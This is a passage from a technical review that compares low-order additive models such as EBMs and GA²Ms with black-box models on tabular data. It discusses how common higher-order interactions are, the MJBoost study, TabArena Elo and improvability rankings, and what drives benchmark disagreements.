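| Three-factor interaction | 383 | 6.8% |
| Four-factor interaction | 141 | 2.8% |

The shares fall at higher orders, as the hypothesis predicts. Effect sizes fall too. The median single-factor effect was about four times as large as the median two-factor interaction, which was more than twice as large as the median three-factor one. Interactions also tended to involve factors that mattered on their own. A two-factor interaction was active in 33 percent of cases when both factors had active effects of their own, and in 0.48 percent when neither did.

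Li still advises caution. Many of the two-factor and three-factor interactions were larger than the median single-factor effect. An experiment with seven factors has 35 possible three-factor interactions, so if 6.8 percent of them are active, we would expect two or three. In an experiment on drag in a disengaged clutch, nine of the 21 two-factor interactions were active. Taking the logarithm of the drag, which sometimes removes interactions, raised the number to 12.

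Roughly 5 percent of inactive effects pass the threshold by chance, so the 6.8 percent for three-factor interactions may be mostly false alarms. The threshold is also based on the median size of the effects in the same experiment, so an effect counts as active only if it is large relative to the others. Many modest interactions could fall below the threshold and still together account for a lot of variance.

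Some black boxes use mostly low-order terms. Owen and Hoyt (2021), in *Efficient Estimation of the ANOVA Mean Dimension*, studied a neural network that recognises handwritten digits from 784 pixels. They calculated its mean dimension, the average order of its ANOVA terms weighted by variance. The ten outputs they examined had mean dimensions between 1.35 and 2.0. Since every term has an order of at least one, a mean of 1.35 leaves at most 17.5 percent of the variance for orders three and above, while a mean of 2.0 leaves up to half. The calculation treats the pixels as independent, although pixels in pictures of digits depend on each other.

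### Noise and sample size

Whether missing 1 percent of the variance matters depends mostly on the noise. Even a perfect model has error from noise, and leaving out interactions adds to it. If the missing interactions account for a share m of the variance and noise accounts for a share s, the RMSE rises by a factor of √(1 + m/s).

If noise accounts for 1 percent of the variance and the pair model misses another 1 percent, the RMSE rises by 41 percent. If noise accounts for 30 percent, missing the same 1 percent raises the RMSE by less than 2 percent. If noise accounts for only 0.1 percent, missing that 1 percent more than triples the RMSE. So a pair model can come close to the best possible accuracy on something as noisy as wages but fall far short of it on the low-noise output of a machine, even if the higher-order terms account for the same share of the variance in both.

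On the other side, each extra term gives the model more room to fit noise. Foucart and Shao count the free numbers in a model of d attributes that each take n values. A model with all terms up to order s has

Σ C(d, r)(n − 1)ʳ, summed over r from 0 to s.

With ten attributes that take four values each, a GAM has 31 free parameters. Adding all the pairwise interactions raises the count to 436, adding all the three-way interactions raises it to 3,676, and allowing interactions of any order raises it to 1,048,576. Without further assumptions, determining the parameters takes at least as many observations as there are parameters.

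In an ordinary least-squares fit, estimating p coefficients from N rows adds at least p/N times the noise variance to the squared error. With 10,000 rows, this is 4 percent of the noise variance for the pair model and 37 percent for the model with triples. If noise is 30 percent of the target's variance, the triples have to account for at least about a tenth of the total variance before including them reduces the error. If noise is 1 percent, about a third of a percent may be enough. Penalties and early stopping reduce this added error but don't remove it. Potts and Schmischke give protection against overfitting as one reason to keep the active set, the list of terms in the model, short.

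### A boosted model with no limit on the order

To find out how much of a real target lies beyond pairs, an analyst needs a model that can learn higher-order terms and then be taken apart. In November 2026, Cheon, Joo and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Boosting with Kolmogorov–Arnold Units for Interpretable Regression beyond Pairwise Interactions*, introduced such a model, called MJBoost. It adds up many units of the form

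h(x) = g(φ₁(x₁) + φ₂(x₂) + … + φₚ(xₚ)).

Each φ is a function of one attribute, and g is a function applied to the sum of the φs. If g is a straight line, the unit is a small GAM. If g is curved, the effect of one attribute depends on all the others in the unit, so a single unit can contain interactions of any order. Some simple functions need several units. For example, x₁x₂ takes two units when the attributes can have either sign, and can be written as ¼[(x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²].

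MJBoost adds the units one at a time, fitting each to the current residuals:

1. Choose several starting points for the inner sum, including an ordinary additive fit and directions along which the residuals curve strongly.
2. Hold the inner sum fixed and fit g as a penalized spline.
3. Hold g fixed, approximate it by its tangent at each row and refit all the inner curves together.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few times, keep the best starting point and refit that unit on all the training rows.
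5. Multiply the unit by a learning rate of 0.3, add it to the model and recalculate the residuals.

A unit may use up to 12 attributes. The method uses cross-validation to choose whether to remove attributes that contribute little to a unit, and whether to fit an ordinary GAM before adding units.

This form also makes the functional ANOVA easy to compute. To find the term for one attribute in an arbitrary black box, an analyst has to average over all the others. In an MJBoost unit, the other attributes affect the output only through what they add to the inner sum. The software computes the distribution of that contribution, averages g over it, and does the same for each pair. The single-attribute curves, the pairwise surfaces and a higher-order remainder add up to the model's prediction.

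Cheon and colleagues first tried MJBoost on simulated data with eight attributes, each drawn uniformly between −1.5 and 1.5. The target depended on the first k attributes through an exponential of a sum of curves, a sine of such a sum or a plain product. Each model was trained on 3,000 rows, with noise equal to a tenth of the target's standard deviation. The errors in the table are RMSEs against the noise-free target, in standard deviations. The "pairs only" column gives MJBoost's error after its terms of order three and above are deleted.

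| Target | k | True share in orders three and above | MJBoost | MJBoost, pairs only | EBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 2 | 0 | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.048 |
| Exponential | 3 | 0.03 | 0.017 | 0.185 | 0.206 |
| Exponential | 6 | 0.10 | 0.053 | 0.327 | 0.372 |
| Sine | 3 | 0.88 | 0.085 | 0.948 | 0.977 |
| Product | 3 | 1.00 | 0.138 | 1.004 | 1.003 |
| Product | 6 | 1.00 | 0.823 | 1.017 | 1.004 |

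These results agree well with the theory. With three attributes in the exponential, only 3 percent of the variance lies beyond pairs, but a pairwise model's error still can't fall below 0.17, the square root of 0.03. EBM's error of 0.206 is close to that minimum, and MJBoost's error is about a twelfth of EBM's. On the products, EBM does no better than predicting the mean.

The exponential and sine targets favor MJBoost, though, because each has exactly the form of a single unit. Even a plain GAM with a log link could represent the exponential perfectly. The product is a harder test, and MJBoost's error rises from 0.138 with three attributes to 0.823 with six. The decomposition recovered the true variance shares to within 0.04 for the exponentials, the sines, and products of up to four attributes, but for the product of six it assigned 18 percent of the variance to curves and pairs that should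 have had none.

### What 35 fitted models contain

Cheon and colleagues then fitted MJBoost to the 35 regression tasks in the public benchmark OpenML-CTR23, which have between 517 and 72,000 rows, and decomposed one fitted model per task. Single-attribute terms accounted for a median of 95 percent of the variance of the predictions, and single-attribute and pair terms together accounted for a median of 99.2 percent. This is the best evidence so far that sparsity of effects is common in tabular data, although it describes the fitted models, which may have missed higher-order terms that were hard to learn.

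Deleting the higher-order terms raised the test RMSE by a median of 4.1 percent. On house prices around Seattle, for instance, it rose from $100,200 to $104,100. But it rose by more than 250 percent on four tasks, including computer game frame rates (1,981 percent) and video conversion time (1,166 percent).

The frame-rate task shows how error can grow many times over even when the missing share of the variance is small. The full model's RMSE was only 0.4 percent of the target's standard deviation, so even a small added error would be large by comparison. An RMSE about 21 times as large is still only 8 percent of the standard deviation, or 0.7 percent of the variance.

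An analyst who wanted a pair model would train one from the start, so these increases don't measure the accuracy lost by using one. The next table compares truncation with training a pair model (an EBM), giving each error as a multiple of the full MJBoost model's error. The truncation figures come from one train-test split. The EBM figures come from the same split for house prices and airfoil noise, and are averages over ten splits for the other tasks.

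| Task | MJBoost after deleting orders three and above | EBM |
|---|---|---|
| House prices | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Airfoil noise | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| Ship propulsion | 3.5 | 17 |
| Auction verification | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| Video conversion | 12.7 | 6.1 |
| Frame rates | 20.8 | 7.0 |

The airfoil task is to predict the noise of a wing section from five attributes, such as the frequency and the angle of the wing. The full model had an RMSE of 1.10 decibels. Deleting its higher-order terms raised the error to 3.41, but EBM, which also lacks them, reached 1.55.

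This happens because the five attributes depend on one another. For example, a longer wing section develops a thicker layer of slow air. MJBoost's decomposition averages over the attributes as if they were independent, so its terms depend partly on combinations of values that never occur. Suppose the target is x₁x₂x₃, with all three attributes centred on zero and x₃ always equal to x₂. A decomposition that assumes independence puts the whole function into the triple term, so deleting that term leaves a model that always predicts zero. A pair model trained on the same data can learn x₁x₂² and make no error.

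Hegland and Pestov show that dropping higher-order interactions gives a mean squared error at most κ times that of the best pair model, where κ measures how far the attributes are from being independent. κ is 1 when they are independent, and it has no upper limit when some combinations of attribute values never occur.

The pattern is reversed for ship propulsion, where the truncated model had a much lower error than EBM, although both contain only curves and pair surfaces. Leaving out higher-order interactions therefore can't explain the difference between them. The target is very smooth and almost free of noise, so the small steps in EBM's curves are a more likely cause.

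To measure the contribution of higher orders more cleanly, Cheon and colleagues limited MJBoost's units to two attributes before training, using the seven data sets on which they had designed the method. The RMSE rose by an average of 15.6 percent. It rose by 65 percent on airfoil noise and 32 percent on the energy efficiency of buildings, but by only 2 to 5 percent on four of the others. The airfoil figure may overstate the contribution of higher orders, since EBM did better on that data than the restricted MJBoost.

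Across the 35 benchmark tasks, MJBoost had a significantly lower RMSE than EBM on 21, a significantly higher one on two and no clear difference on 12. A tuned boosted-tree model, LightGBM, had a better average rank than either. Cheon and colleagues report that MJBoost's RMSE was 29.1 percent lower than EBM's by geometric mean, but a few very large gains dominate that average. The median reduction is 6 percent. EBM ran on its default settings, while MJBoost's settings were selected from 16 configurations by cross-validation, so not all of the 6 percent comes from higher-order terms.

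One of MJBoost's two clear defeats was on a table with 1,059 rows and 116 attributes, where it may well have overfitted. But its freedom to use interactions among more than two attributes doesn't explain the defeat by itself, because LightGBM also has no strict two-attribute limit and did better than EBM on the same table.

MJBoost lost its advantage when the target was a yes-or-no answer. Cheon and colleagues compared log-loss, which penalizes confident wrong predictions most heavily, on 32 such tasks. MJBoost did significantly better than EBM on three and significantly worse on eight. One of the eight was to tell whether the first player had won a finished game of noughts and crosses. A win depends on three squares at a time, but EBM still ranked the boards perfectly to four decimal places.

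A low-order model can succeed on a task with a higher-order interaction because it adds its terms on the log-odds scale. Suppose the answer is yes when three binary attributes all equal 1 and no otherwise. On the probability scale, this is a three-way interaction. But if the log-odds are c(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2.5) with a large c, the probability is close to 1 when all three attributes equal 1 and close to 0 otherwise, so three linear terms are enough and no interaction terms are needed.

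## How do they rank against black boxes in large benchmarks?

On most real tables, stopping at pairwise interactions seems to raise error by a few percent, and on some it raises error far more. How much a few percent affects an EBM's rank against forests, boosted trees and neural networks depends on how close those models are to one another, so ranking them requires many data sets. In TabArena, a benchmark of 51 data sets, a tuned EBM beats a tuned random forest more often than not, loses to tuned boosted trees about two times in three, and almost never beats the best tabular foundation models.

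### Early claims of parity

In *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression* (2012), Lou and colleagues presented the first large-scale comparison of methods for fitting GAMs and argued that GAMs were more accurate than simple linear models. A year later, they added pairwise interactions and reported that the resulting models, GA²Ms, did almost as well as the best unrestricted models on several real data sets.

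InterpretML's introduction, reproduced in the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms, describes EBMs as being as accurate as random forests and gradient boosted trees, and supports this with a table of AUCs. In the first row, on data about adults' incomes, logistic regression scores 0.907 and the random forest 0.903. A random forest that scores below logistic regression on data of this kind probably hasn't had much tuning, so beating it is weak evidence that EBMs match black boxes.

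Independent tests came later. Zschech, Weinzierl and colleagues (2022), in *GAM(E) CHANGER OR NOT?*, noted that the newer kinds of GAM had been tested only by their developers. They compared five kinds with six common models on twelve data sets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

### A comparison on 20 data sets

The same group (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) then ran a larger test in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, comparing seven GAMs with seven common models on 20 data sets. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) describes the design in more detail. Half the data sets were regression tasks and half had a yes-or-no target. Two of the common models, decision trees and linear or logistic regression, were readable. The other five were black boxes: a random forest, two boosted-tree programs (XGBoost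 and CatBoost), an ordinary neural network and TabNet, a neural network designed for tables.

Kruschel and colleagues tuned every model and compared them using cross-validation. This took 68,500 runs, about 245 for each model on each data set, so weak tuning is not an obvious problem. They again concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability in tabular data. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025), a review of 143 papers, also found no consistent winner between GAMs and neural networks.

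The absence of a *strict* trade-off is a fairly weak conclusion. It means that a black box doesn't always win, but one could still win most of the time. Twenty data sets are also too few to detect a moderate difference reliably. Suppose boosted trees truly beat EBMs on 71 percent of tables, which is roughly what TabArena suggests. We would then expect them to win on about 14 tables out of 20. A sign test, which calculates how often a fair coin would give a result at least as lopsided, needs 15 wins out of 20 for significance at the 5 percent level. The boosted trees would reach that threshold only 46 percent of the time. They would reach it even less often with ten tables of one type, where the test needs nine wins.

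The study by Kruschel and colleagues is good evidence that interpretable models are not far less accurate than black boxes on tabular data, but it can't show whether they are equally accurate or moderately worse.

### How TabArena works

Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) built *TabArena* to provide a benchmark with strong baselines and suitable data. They kept 51 of the 1,053 data sets they reviewed from 13 earlier benchmarks. Each had to come from a real prediction task where splitting the rows at random makes sense, and have between 500 and 250,000 training rows. They discarded duplicates, tables derived from images or other non-tabular material, and tables generated by a deterministic function.

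Most models run with their default settings and with 200 random configurations. For every configuration, TabArena trains eight copies of the model, each leaving out a different eighth of the training rows, and averages their predictions. The rows left out provide a validation score. The leaderboard then lists up to three versions of each model:

- The default version uses the developers' standard settings.
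- The tuned version uses the configuration with the best validation score.
- The tuned and ensembled version takes a weighted average of several configurations.

EBM got a fair chance, since its own developers supplied the ranges of settings to search.

Researchers can add new models, and by October 2026 the leaderboard had 99 entries, counting different versions separately. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) reproduce the leaderboard in *TabAbax*, a report on their own foundation model.

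The main score is an Elo rating, which comes from chess. On each data set, the model with the lower test error beats the other. The ratings are chosen so that the difference D between two models predicts how often the first one wins:

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

The random forest with default settings has a rating of 1000 by definition. The tuned and ensembled EBM leads the tuned and ensembled forest by 81 points, which is an expected win rate of 61 percent under the formula. This estimate is based on the results of all the models, so the actual share of data sets on which EBM beat the forest may differ a little.

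The table gives the ratings over all 51 data sets. Every model is tuned and ensembled except Kumo-Tabular, a foundation model run with its default settings. RealMLP is a neural network trained separately on each data set, and APLR is the additive model made of straight-line segments.

| Model | Elo | 95% interval | EBM's expected win rate against it | Improvability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | 1957 | 1858–2118 | 2% | 4.4% |
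| RealMLP | 1476 | 1435–1519 | 22% | 15.1% |
| LightGBM | 1411 | 1384–1437 | 29% | 17.1% |
| XGBoost | 1359 | 1330–1388 | 35% | 17.8% |
| EBM | 1254 | 1215–1290 | – | 20.6% |
| APLR | 1185 | 1124–1226 | 60% | 22.3% |
| Random forest | 1173 | 1127–1224 | 61% | 22.7% |
| Linear model | 988 | 884–1058 | 82% | 33.8% |

How well EBM ranks depends heavily on which black box it is compared with. EBM now has a higher rating than the random forest, Breiman's example of a model that gains accuracy by giving up interpretability, though the two intervals overlap slightly. Boosted trees are clearly ahead of EBM. Foundation models, most of them from 2025 or 2026, hold all of the top 20 places, and EBM is 58th.

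### The size of the errors

An Elo rating counts a tiny win the same as a huge one, so the last column gives improvability, which takes the size of the difference into account. A model's improvability is the percentage by which its error would fall if the analyst switched to the best model for each data set, averaged over all data sets. The error is 1 minus the AUC for yes-or-no targets and the RMSE for regression.

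EBM's improvability of 20.6 percent therefore means that the best of the 99 entries on a data set had, on average, an error about a fifth lower than EBM's. If the best error is set to 100, EBM's error is about 126, LightGBM's 121, the forest's 129 and Kumo-Tabular's 105. These conversions are rough, because an average of percentages does not convert exactly into an average of errors.

By this measure, EBM's errors are about 4 percent larger than LightGBM's. If LightGBM had an AUC of 0.900, for example, EBM would have about 0.896. The gap is much smaller than losing 71 percent of the time suggests. In many applications, a difference of 0.004 in AUC would be too small to matter, and an analyst could reasonably accept it in exchange for a model that can be plotted.

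EBM's errors are about 20 percent larger than those of Kumo-Tabular, the best foundation model. That gap is several times the one between EBM and LightGBM, so it is harder to dismiss. Much of it comes from models that didn't exist when Rudin called the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. At that time, the strongest black boxes for tabular data were forests, boosted trees and ordinary neural networks.

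### Classification and regression

The overall ratings combine TabArena's 38 classification data sets and 13 regression data sets, but the results differ greatly between the two kinds of task. The versions are the same as in the previous table.

| Model | Elo, classification | Improvability | Elo, regression | Improvability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | 1920 | 5.7% | 2395 | 0.7% |
| LightGBM | 1416 | 19.3% | 1515 | 10.6% |
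| XGBoost | 1365 | 20.1% | 1444 | 11.1% |
| EBM | 1302 | 22.1% | 1150 | 16.4% |
| APLR | 1237 | 23.8% | 1036 | 17.9% |
| Random forest | 1185 | 25.0% | 1183 | 15.9% |
| Linear model | 1070 | 32.1% | 435 | 38.7% |

In classification, EBM has an expected win rate of 66 percent against the forest and 34 percent against LightGBM. The intervals for EBM and the forest don't overlap, so EBM's lead is fairly secure.

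In regression, EBM's expected win rate falls to 45 percent against the forest and 11 percent against LightGBM. The deficit against the forest is too small to mean much, since it is based on only 13 data sets and the interval for EBM's rating extends 190 points downwards. The deficit against LightGBM is much larger. Converted from improvability, EBM's RMSE is about 7 percent higher than LightGBM's, compared with a gap of about 3.5 percent in classification.

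Relative to the forest, APLR also does worse in regression than in classification, so the pattern isn't specific to EBM's small steps. Less noise in the regression targets or the log-odds scale in classification could explain it, but we can't separate these explanations from the benchmark results alone.

The mix of tasks also affects the overall score. Three quarters of TabArena's data sets are classification tasks. If half were regression tasks, EBM's expected win rate would drop from 61 to about 56 percent against the forest and from 29 to about 23 percent against LightGBM.

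### Is an ensemble of EBMs still additive?

The best EBM entry is a weighted average of several configurations, each an average of eight copies. If the weighted average were no longer a sum of curves and surfaces, we could learn little about readable models from its score.

In regression the average is still a GA²M, as long as the link function leaves the target unchanged. If the models F₁, F₂ and so on are sums of curves and surfaces, and their weights are w₁, w₂ and so on, the combined curve for attribute j is

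f̄ⱼ(xⱼ) = w₁f₁ⱼ(xⱼ) + w₂f₂ⱼ(xⱼ) + …

The same holds for each surface. An analyst can add up the curves once and then discard the separate models, as EBM discards its trees.

However, the combined model has a surface for every pair that any of its members uses. The pairs FAST selects change noticeably with the sample, so eight copies trained on different rows will probably not all have the same ones. If two EBMs each have 200 surfaces, InterpretML's default for a regression table with 40 attributes, and share half of them, their average is still additive but has 300 surfaces for a reader to examine.

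Classification is different because an EBM adds its terms on the log-odds scale, while ensembles usually average probabilities. For example, two models might each use one of two binary attributes, x₁ and x₂. Model A uses only x₁, with log-odds of −4 when x₁ = 0 and 0 when x₁ = 1. Model B uses only x₂ in the same way, so neither model contains an interaction.

| x₁, x₂ | Probability from A | Probability from B | Average probability | Log-odds of the average | Average of the log-odds |
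|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 | −4.00 | −4 |
| 1, 0 | 0.500 | 0.018 | 0.259 | −1.05 | −2 |
| 0, 1 | 0.018 | 0.500 | 0.259 | −1.05 | −2 |
| 1, 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.00 | 0 |

In the column for the averaged probabilities, changing x₁ from 0 to 1 adds 2.95 to the log-odds when x₂ is 0, but only 1.05 when x₂ is 1. Averaging the probabilities has created an interaction that neither model had. With more attributes, it can create interactions of order three and above, which no GA²M can represent. Averaging the log-odds avoids this problem because a weighted average of sums is again a sum, as the last column shows.

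Strictly speaking, then, an ensemble that averages probabilities is not a GA²M in classification. The effect in TabArena is probably small, because copies trained on mostly the same rows are unlikely to differ as much as A and B do. When their log-odds are close, averaging probabilities gives nearly the same answer as averaging log-odds.

The implied win rates are almost the same without the last stage of ensembling. The tuned EBM is rated 1220, against 1138 for the tuned forest and 1368 for tuned LightGBM, which implies that EBM beats the forest 62 percent of the time and LightGBM 30 percent of the time. For an analyst who insists on a single EBM configuration but would accept any version of LightGBM, the LightGBM rating rises to 1411 and EBM's chance of winning falls to 25 percent.

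### EBM and LightGBM on two older suites

The MJBoost study provides a second comparison of EBM and LightGBM, on different data. Cheon and colleagues ran both as baselines for their own model. They used EBM's default settings and chose the best of 12 LightGBM configurations by cross-validation within the training rows.

On the 35 regression tasks of OpenML-CTR23, LightGBM had a mean rank of 1.49 and EBM 2.71, where 1 is best and 3 is worst, so EBM must have come last on most of the tasks. On 32 binary classification tasks from OpenML-CC18, the mean AUC was 0.895 for EBM and 0.894 for LightGBM.

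As in TabArena, EBM clearly loses in regression but comes much closer in classification. The default settings put EBM at a disadvantage, but probably not a large one. In TabArena's regression tasks, tuning raises EBM's expected win rate against tuned LightGBM only from 9 to 12 percent.

The equal AUCs can be consistent with TabArena, where LightGBM wins about two thirds of the classification contests, because a win rate ignores the size of each win. Suppose LightGBM's AUC is higher by 0.004 on 22 of the 32 tasks, and EBM's is higher by 0.012 on the other ten. LightGBM then wins 69 percent of the time, but EBM's mean AUC is higher by 0.001. The mean also doesn't account for differences in task difficulty. A gain from 0.98 to 0.99 halves the error but raises the mean no more than a gain from 0.70 to 0.71.

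### Why benchmarks disagree

Much of the disagreement over parity comes from tuning. The next table gives the overall TabArena ratings of five models in each version.

| Model | Default | Tuned | Tuned and ensembled | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBM | 1192 | 1220 | 1254 | 63 |
| Random forest | 1000 | 1138 | 1173 | 173 |
| XGBoost | 1209 | 1336 | 1359 | 150 |
| LightGBM | 1184 | 1368 | 1411 | 227 |
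| CatBoost | 1361 | 1389 | 1400 | 39 |

With default settings, EBM is level with LightGBM and XGBoost and has an expected win rate of 75 percent against the forest. InterpretML's claim of parity is therefore about right for untuned models, except that CatBoost is well ahead. LightGBM gains 227 points from tuning and ensembling, while EBM gains 63. Benchmarks will therefore tend to show parity when the baselines are lightly tuned and a gap when they are thoroughly tuned, even if the data are the same and the results are reported correctly.

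The choice of data sets also affects the ranking. Only 8 of the 35 regression data sets in OpenML-CTR23 and 9 of the 72 data sets in OpenML-CC18 met the criteria of Erickson and colleagues. The data set of finished noughts and crosses games, for example, fails because the criteria exclude data generated by a deterministic function. Such data have no noise, which can widen the gap between low-order models and black boxes. Several small, easy data sets on which every model scores nearly the same can instead make a benchmark look like a draw.

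Results for two other models suggest how much the choice of data sets can matter. Cheng and colleagues also list results for BeyondArena, a suite of 142 data sets, some of which are split by group or by time instead of at random. BeyondArena has no EBM entry, but it does include the linear model and the tuned and ensembled forest. The forest leads the linear model by 186 points in TabArena but by only 43 in BeyondArena, which lowers its expected win rate against the linear model from 74 to 56 percent. EBM leads the forest by only 81 points in TabArena, so a different selection of data sets could plausibly double that lead or remove it.

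Benchmarks also differ in how they combine results. Ranks and Elo ratings exaggerate small, consistent differences, as the comparison between EBM and LightGBM illustrates, and can also hide large ones. Kumo-Tabular leads EBM by 1,245 Elo points in regression and 618 in classification, but the difference in improvability is about 16 percentage points in both.

Tschalzev, Lüdtke and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Aggregation*, tested what these scores reward by adding imaginary models to the TabArena results. One model came sixth on every data set but ranked first by Elo, because no real model was as consistent. Another came first on more than half the data sets and last on the others, and it missed the top ten on four of the five main measures. Elo therefore favours a model that rarely does badly over one that is excellent on some data sets and poor on others.

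This is a problem for anyone deciding whether to use an EBM, because the decision usually concerns one table. An EBM could match the best black box on a third of all tables, fall far behind on the rest, and still get a mediocre rating. Tschalzev and colleagues propose a more useful measure called sufficiency, the number of data sets on which the best model is not significantly better than the model in question, judged by a test on repeated splits of the data. In their analysis of 27 models, RealMLP was sufficient on only two of the 51 data sets, although its overall rating is high. A lower-rated model can be sufficient on more data sets, so we can't infer from EBM's Elo rating how often it matches the best model.

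Many of the comparisons come from people promoting one of the models. Lou and colleagues tested their own GA²Ms, and InterpretML's developers tested their own EBMs. Dimitriadis and colleagues place their spline-based GA²M, CoGA²M, in the top third of the TALENT benchmark. It came 7th of 32 in classification but 11th of 29 in regression, which is slightly outside the top third. Developers know how to get good results from their own model and have less reason to spend time on competing models. They can also keep improving their model until it does well on the chosen data.

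Cheon and colleagues had an interest in MJBoost beating both EBM and LightGBM, but not in how those two ranked against each other. Their comparison of EBM with LightGBM is therefore more trustworthy than their comparison of either one with MJBoost. TabArena's creators also have an interest, since their affiliations include Prior Labs, the company behind the TabPFN foundation models, but that gives them no obvious reason to favour LightGBM over EBM, or EBM over a forest.

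## On what kinds of data does the gap close or widen?

There is less evidence about particular kinds of data than about the overall rankings, but it suggests that low-order models compare best with black boxes on small or noisy tables, and often on new combinations of familiar values. They tend to fall behind when there is enough precise data to learn higher-order interactions, and they are a poor choice when the attributes are pixels or words.

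### Rows and columns

*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, by Jessica Doohan, Lucas Kook and Kevin Burke, reviews 143 papers that tested a GAM and a neural network on the same real data. The papers cover 430 data sets. The researchers who ran the tests preferred the network on 27 percent of the data sets and the GAM on 19 percent, and often gave no clear verdict.

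To find out what influenced the results, Doohan and colleagues divided the GAM's error by the network's and took the logarithm. A tie gives 0, and a GAM error 10 percent above the network's gives about 0.1. They then fitted a mixed-effects model:

log ratio = constant + effects of known characteristics + paper effect + noise.

The characteristics are the numbers of rows and attributes, the size of the network, the field and the year. The paper effect is a single number shared by all the data sets in one paper. It is necessary because a team that tunes its networks carefully probably does so on every data set, so the team's results are not independent.

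The paper a data set comes from accounts for most of the variation that the characteristics leave unexplained, about 77 percent when the error measure is RMSE and 97 percent when it is AUC. Differences between papers in tuning, data preparation or subject could produce this effect. If every paper had contributed the same number of data sets, the 227 in the RMSE analysis would estimate the average about as precisely as 90 independent ones.

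Networks did better on larger tables and on tables with more attributes, but this pattern was significant only for AUC and faded over time. GAMs led on small tables until about 2017 and networks led on large ones until about 2015, with no significant difference since. In this analysis, "large" means at least 2,800 rows and "many" attributes means ten or more, so it provides little evidence about tables with hundreds of columns.

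Even the AUC result is shaky, because the model estimates 22 coefficients from only 37 papers. Its coefficient for medium-sized tables implies, implausibly, that in 2011 the GAM's relative error was 36 times as high on medium tables as on small ones.

Incomplete reporting makes it harder to tell when the gap closes or widens. Only 21 percent of the data sets came with the number of rows, the number of attributes and the size of the network. Doohan and colleagues kept the others by treating missing values as a separate category. But one of their significant findings is that networks had a relative advantage on tables of unknown size, and this can't guide the choice of a model. Few papers described their tuning well enough for the analysis to include it.

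The networks were also small. Where the papers gave enough detail, the median network had 21 weights, not counting the input layer, and 70 percent had a single hidden layer. The GAMs were mostly sums of curves without pair surfaces. We therefore can't infer from the review how an EBM would do against well-tuned boosted trees.

### Can an analyst predict which model will do well?

In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) avoided the reporting problem by running every model themselves. They tested nine interpretable methods on 137 regression data sets and seven on 79 binary classification data sets. Their results can show where an EBM does well or badly compared with other interpretable models, but not where the accuracy gap is large or small, because they didn't test a black box.

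In regression, EBM had the best average rank. The next group included symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a short formula that fits the data. Linear models, single decision trees and nearest neighbours came last. Billa and colleagues also compared the methods by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than the mean, and negative for anything worse. They found no significant difference in R² between EBM and symbolic regression.

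Symbolic regression can multiply any number of attributes together, so it has no limit on interaction order. It still did not beat EBM, which weakly supports the view that most tables need few higher-order terms. The support is weak because the chosen formulas stayed very short even on large tables, where symbolic regression's performance fell relative to the other methods.

Billa and colleagues then described each data set with a few measurements, such as the strongest correlation between one attribute and the target, the error of a straight-line model, and the error from copying the target of the most similar row. They trained a random forest on these measurements to predict the difference in score between two methods. It predicted part of the difference for most pairs of methods in regression, but in classification it rarely did better than guessing the average difference.

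This contrast may be weaker evidence about classification than it seems. There were fewer classification data sets to learn from, and apart from a slight lead for EBM and poor results for one simple method, the scores overlapped heavily, so there was little difference to predict.

In the regression results, all the methods scored about the same when one attribute correlated strongly with the target, so a black box would probably gain little there. EBM scored lower on tables with many attributes, especially when there were few rows per attribute, while linear models and symbolic regression were less affected. On a table with 200 rows and 100 columns, a linear model is therefore worth trying as well as an EBM.

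### Noise

Besides hiding the loss from missing interactions, noise can push analysts towards simpler models, as *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) argues. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) presents the argument as a path of four steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. Noise in the target makes a model's loss vary more from one sample to another.
2. A flexible model fits the accidents of its own sample and does worse in cross-validation.
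3. The analyst responds by switching to a simpler class of models.
4. In that simpler class, a larger fraction of the models come close to the best achievable loss.

That fraction is the Rashomon ratio, and Rudin argues that when it is large, a simple, accurate model probably exists. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* proves that for ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, adding noise to the attributes works like a stronger penalty and raises the ratio.

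Noise alone does not guarantee a small gap, because Rudin also requires that the simpler functions can approximate the complex ones well. A GA²M cannot do this when the target is a product of three independent centred attributes. In that case, noise can close the gap only by making the three-way interaction too hard for even the black box to learn.

There is little direct evidence on how noise changes the ranking of real models. The closest measurement in the study by Billa and colleagues is the error from predicting each row by copying the most similar one, which rises with noise. Where this error was high, every method scored lower, but their order changed very little, except that nearest neighbours suffered more. The error also rises when the function changes sharply between neighbouring rows, so it isn't a clean test of noise.

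### Unfamiliar inputs

Most benchmarks draw their training and test rows at random from the same table. In practice, a model also has to predict for cases unlike any it was trained on. Dimitriadis and colleagues tested CoGA²M, their spline-based GA²M, on such cases.

For each attribute, CoGA²M combines a straight line with linear and cubic splines at three levels of detail (4, 16 and 64 knots, the points where the pieces of a spline join). The surface for a pair is a weighted sum of products of the two attributes' splines. CoGA²M uses every pair, so a table with 40 attributes gets 780 surfaces. Its rankings on the 300 data sets of the TALENT benchmark come from fixed settings, while other models were extensively tuned, so it might rank higher with tuning.

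To test models on unfamiliar inputs, Dimitriadis and colleagues started with 48 regression tables that had only numerical attributes. They treated each table as a cloud of points, one per row, and cut a connected region out of its interior. They used the rows inside the region for testing and the rest for training and validation. A search program repeatedly adjusted the region to make the rows inside as hard as possible for a simple model (nearest neighbours or a support vector machine) to predict from the rows outside. This produced usable cuts for 40 tables, and the comparison used the hardest group of cuts for each.

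They then measured how far each model's R² fell from an ordinary random split to the cut-out region. CoGA²M's R² fell less than LightGBM's on 18 of the 22 datasets they kept for the final comparison, and was higher inside the region on 16. The table shows five of the 22 datasets and one that they excluded.

| Data set | CoGA²M, random split | CoGA²M, cut-out region | LightGBM, random split | LightGBM, cut-out region |
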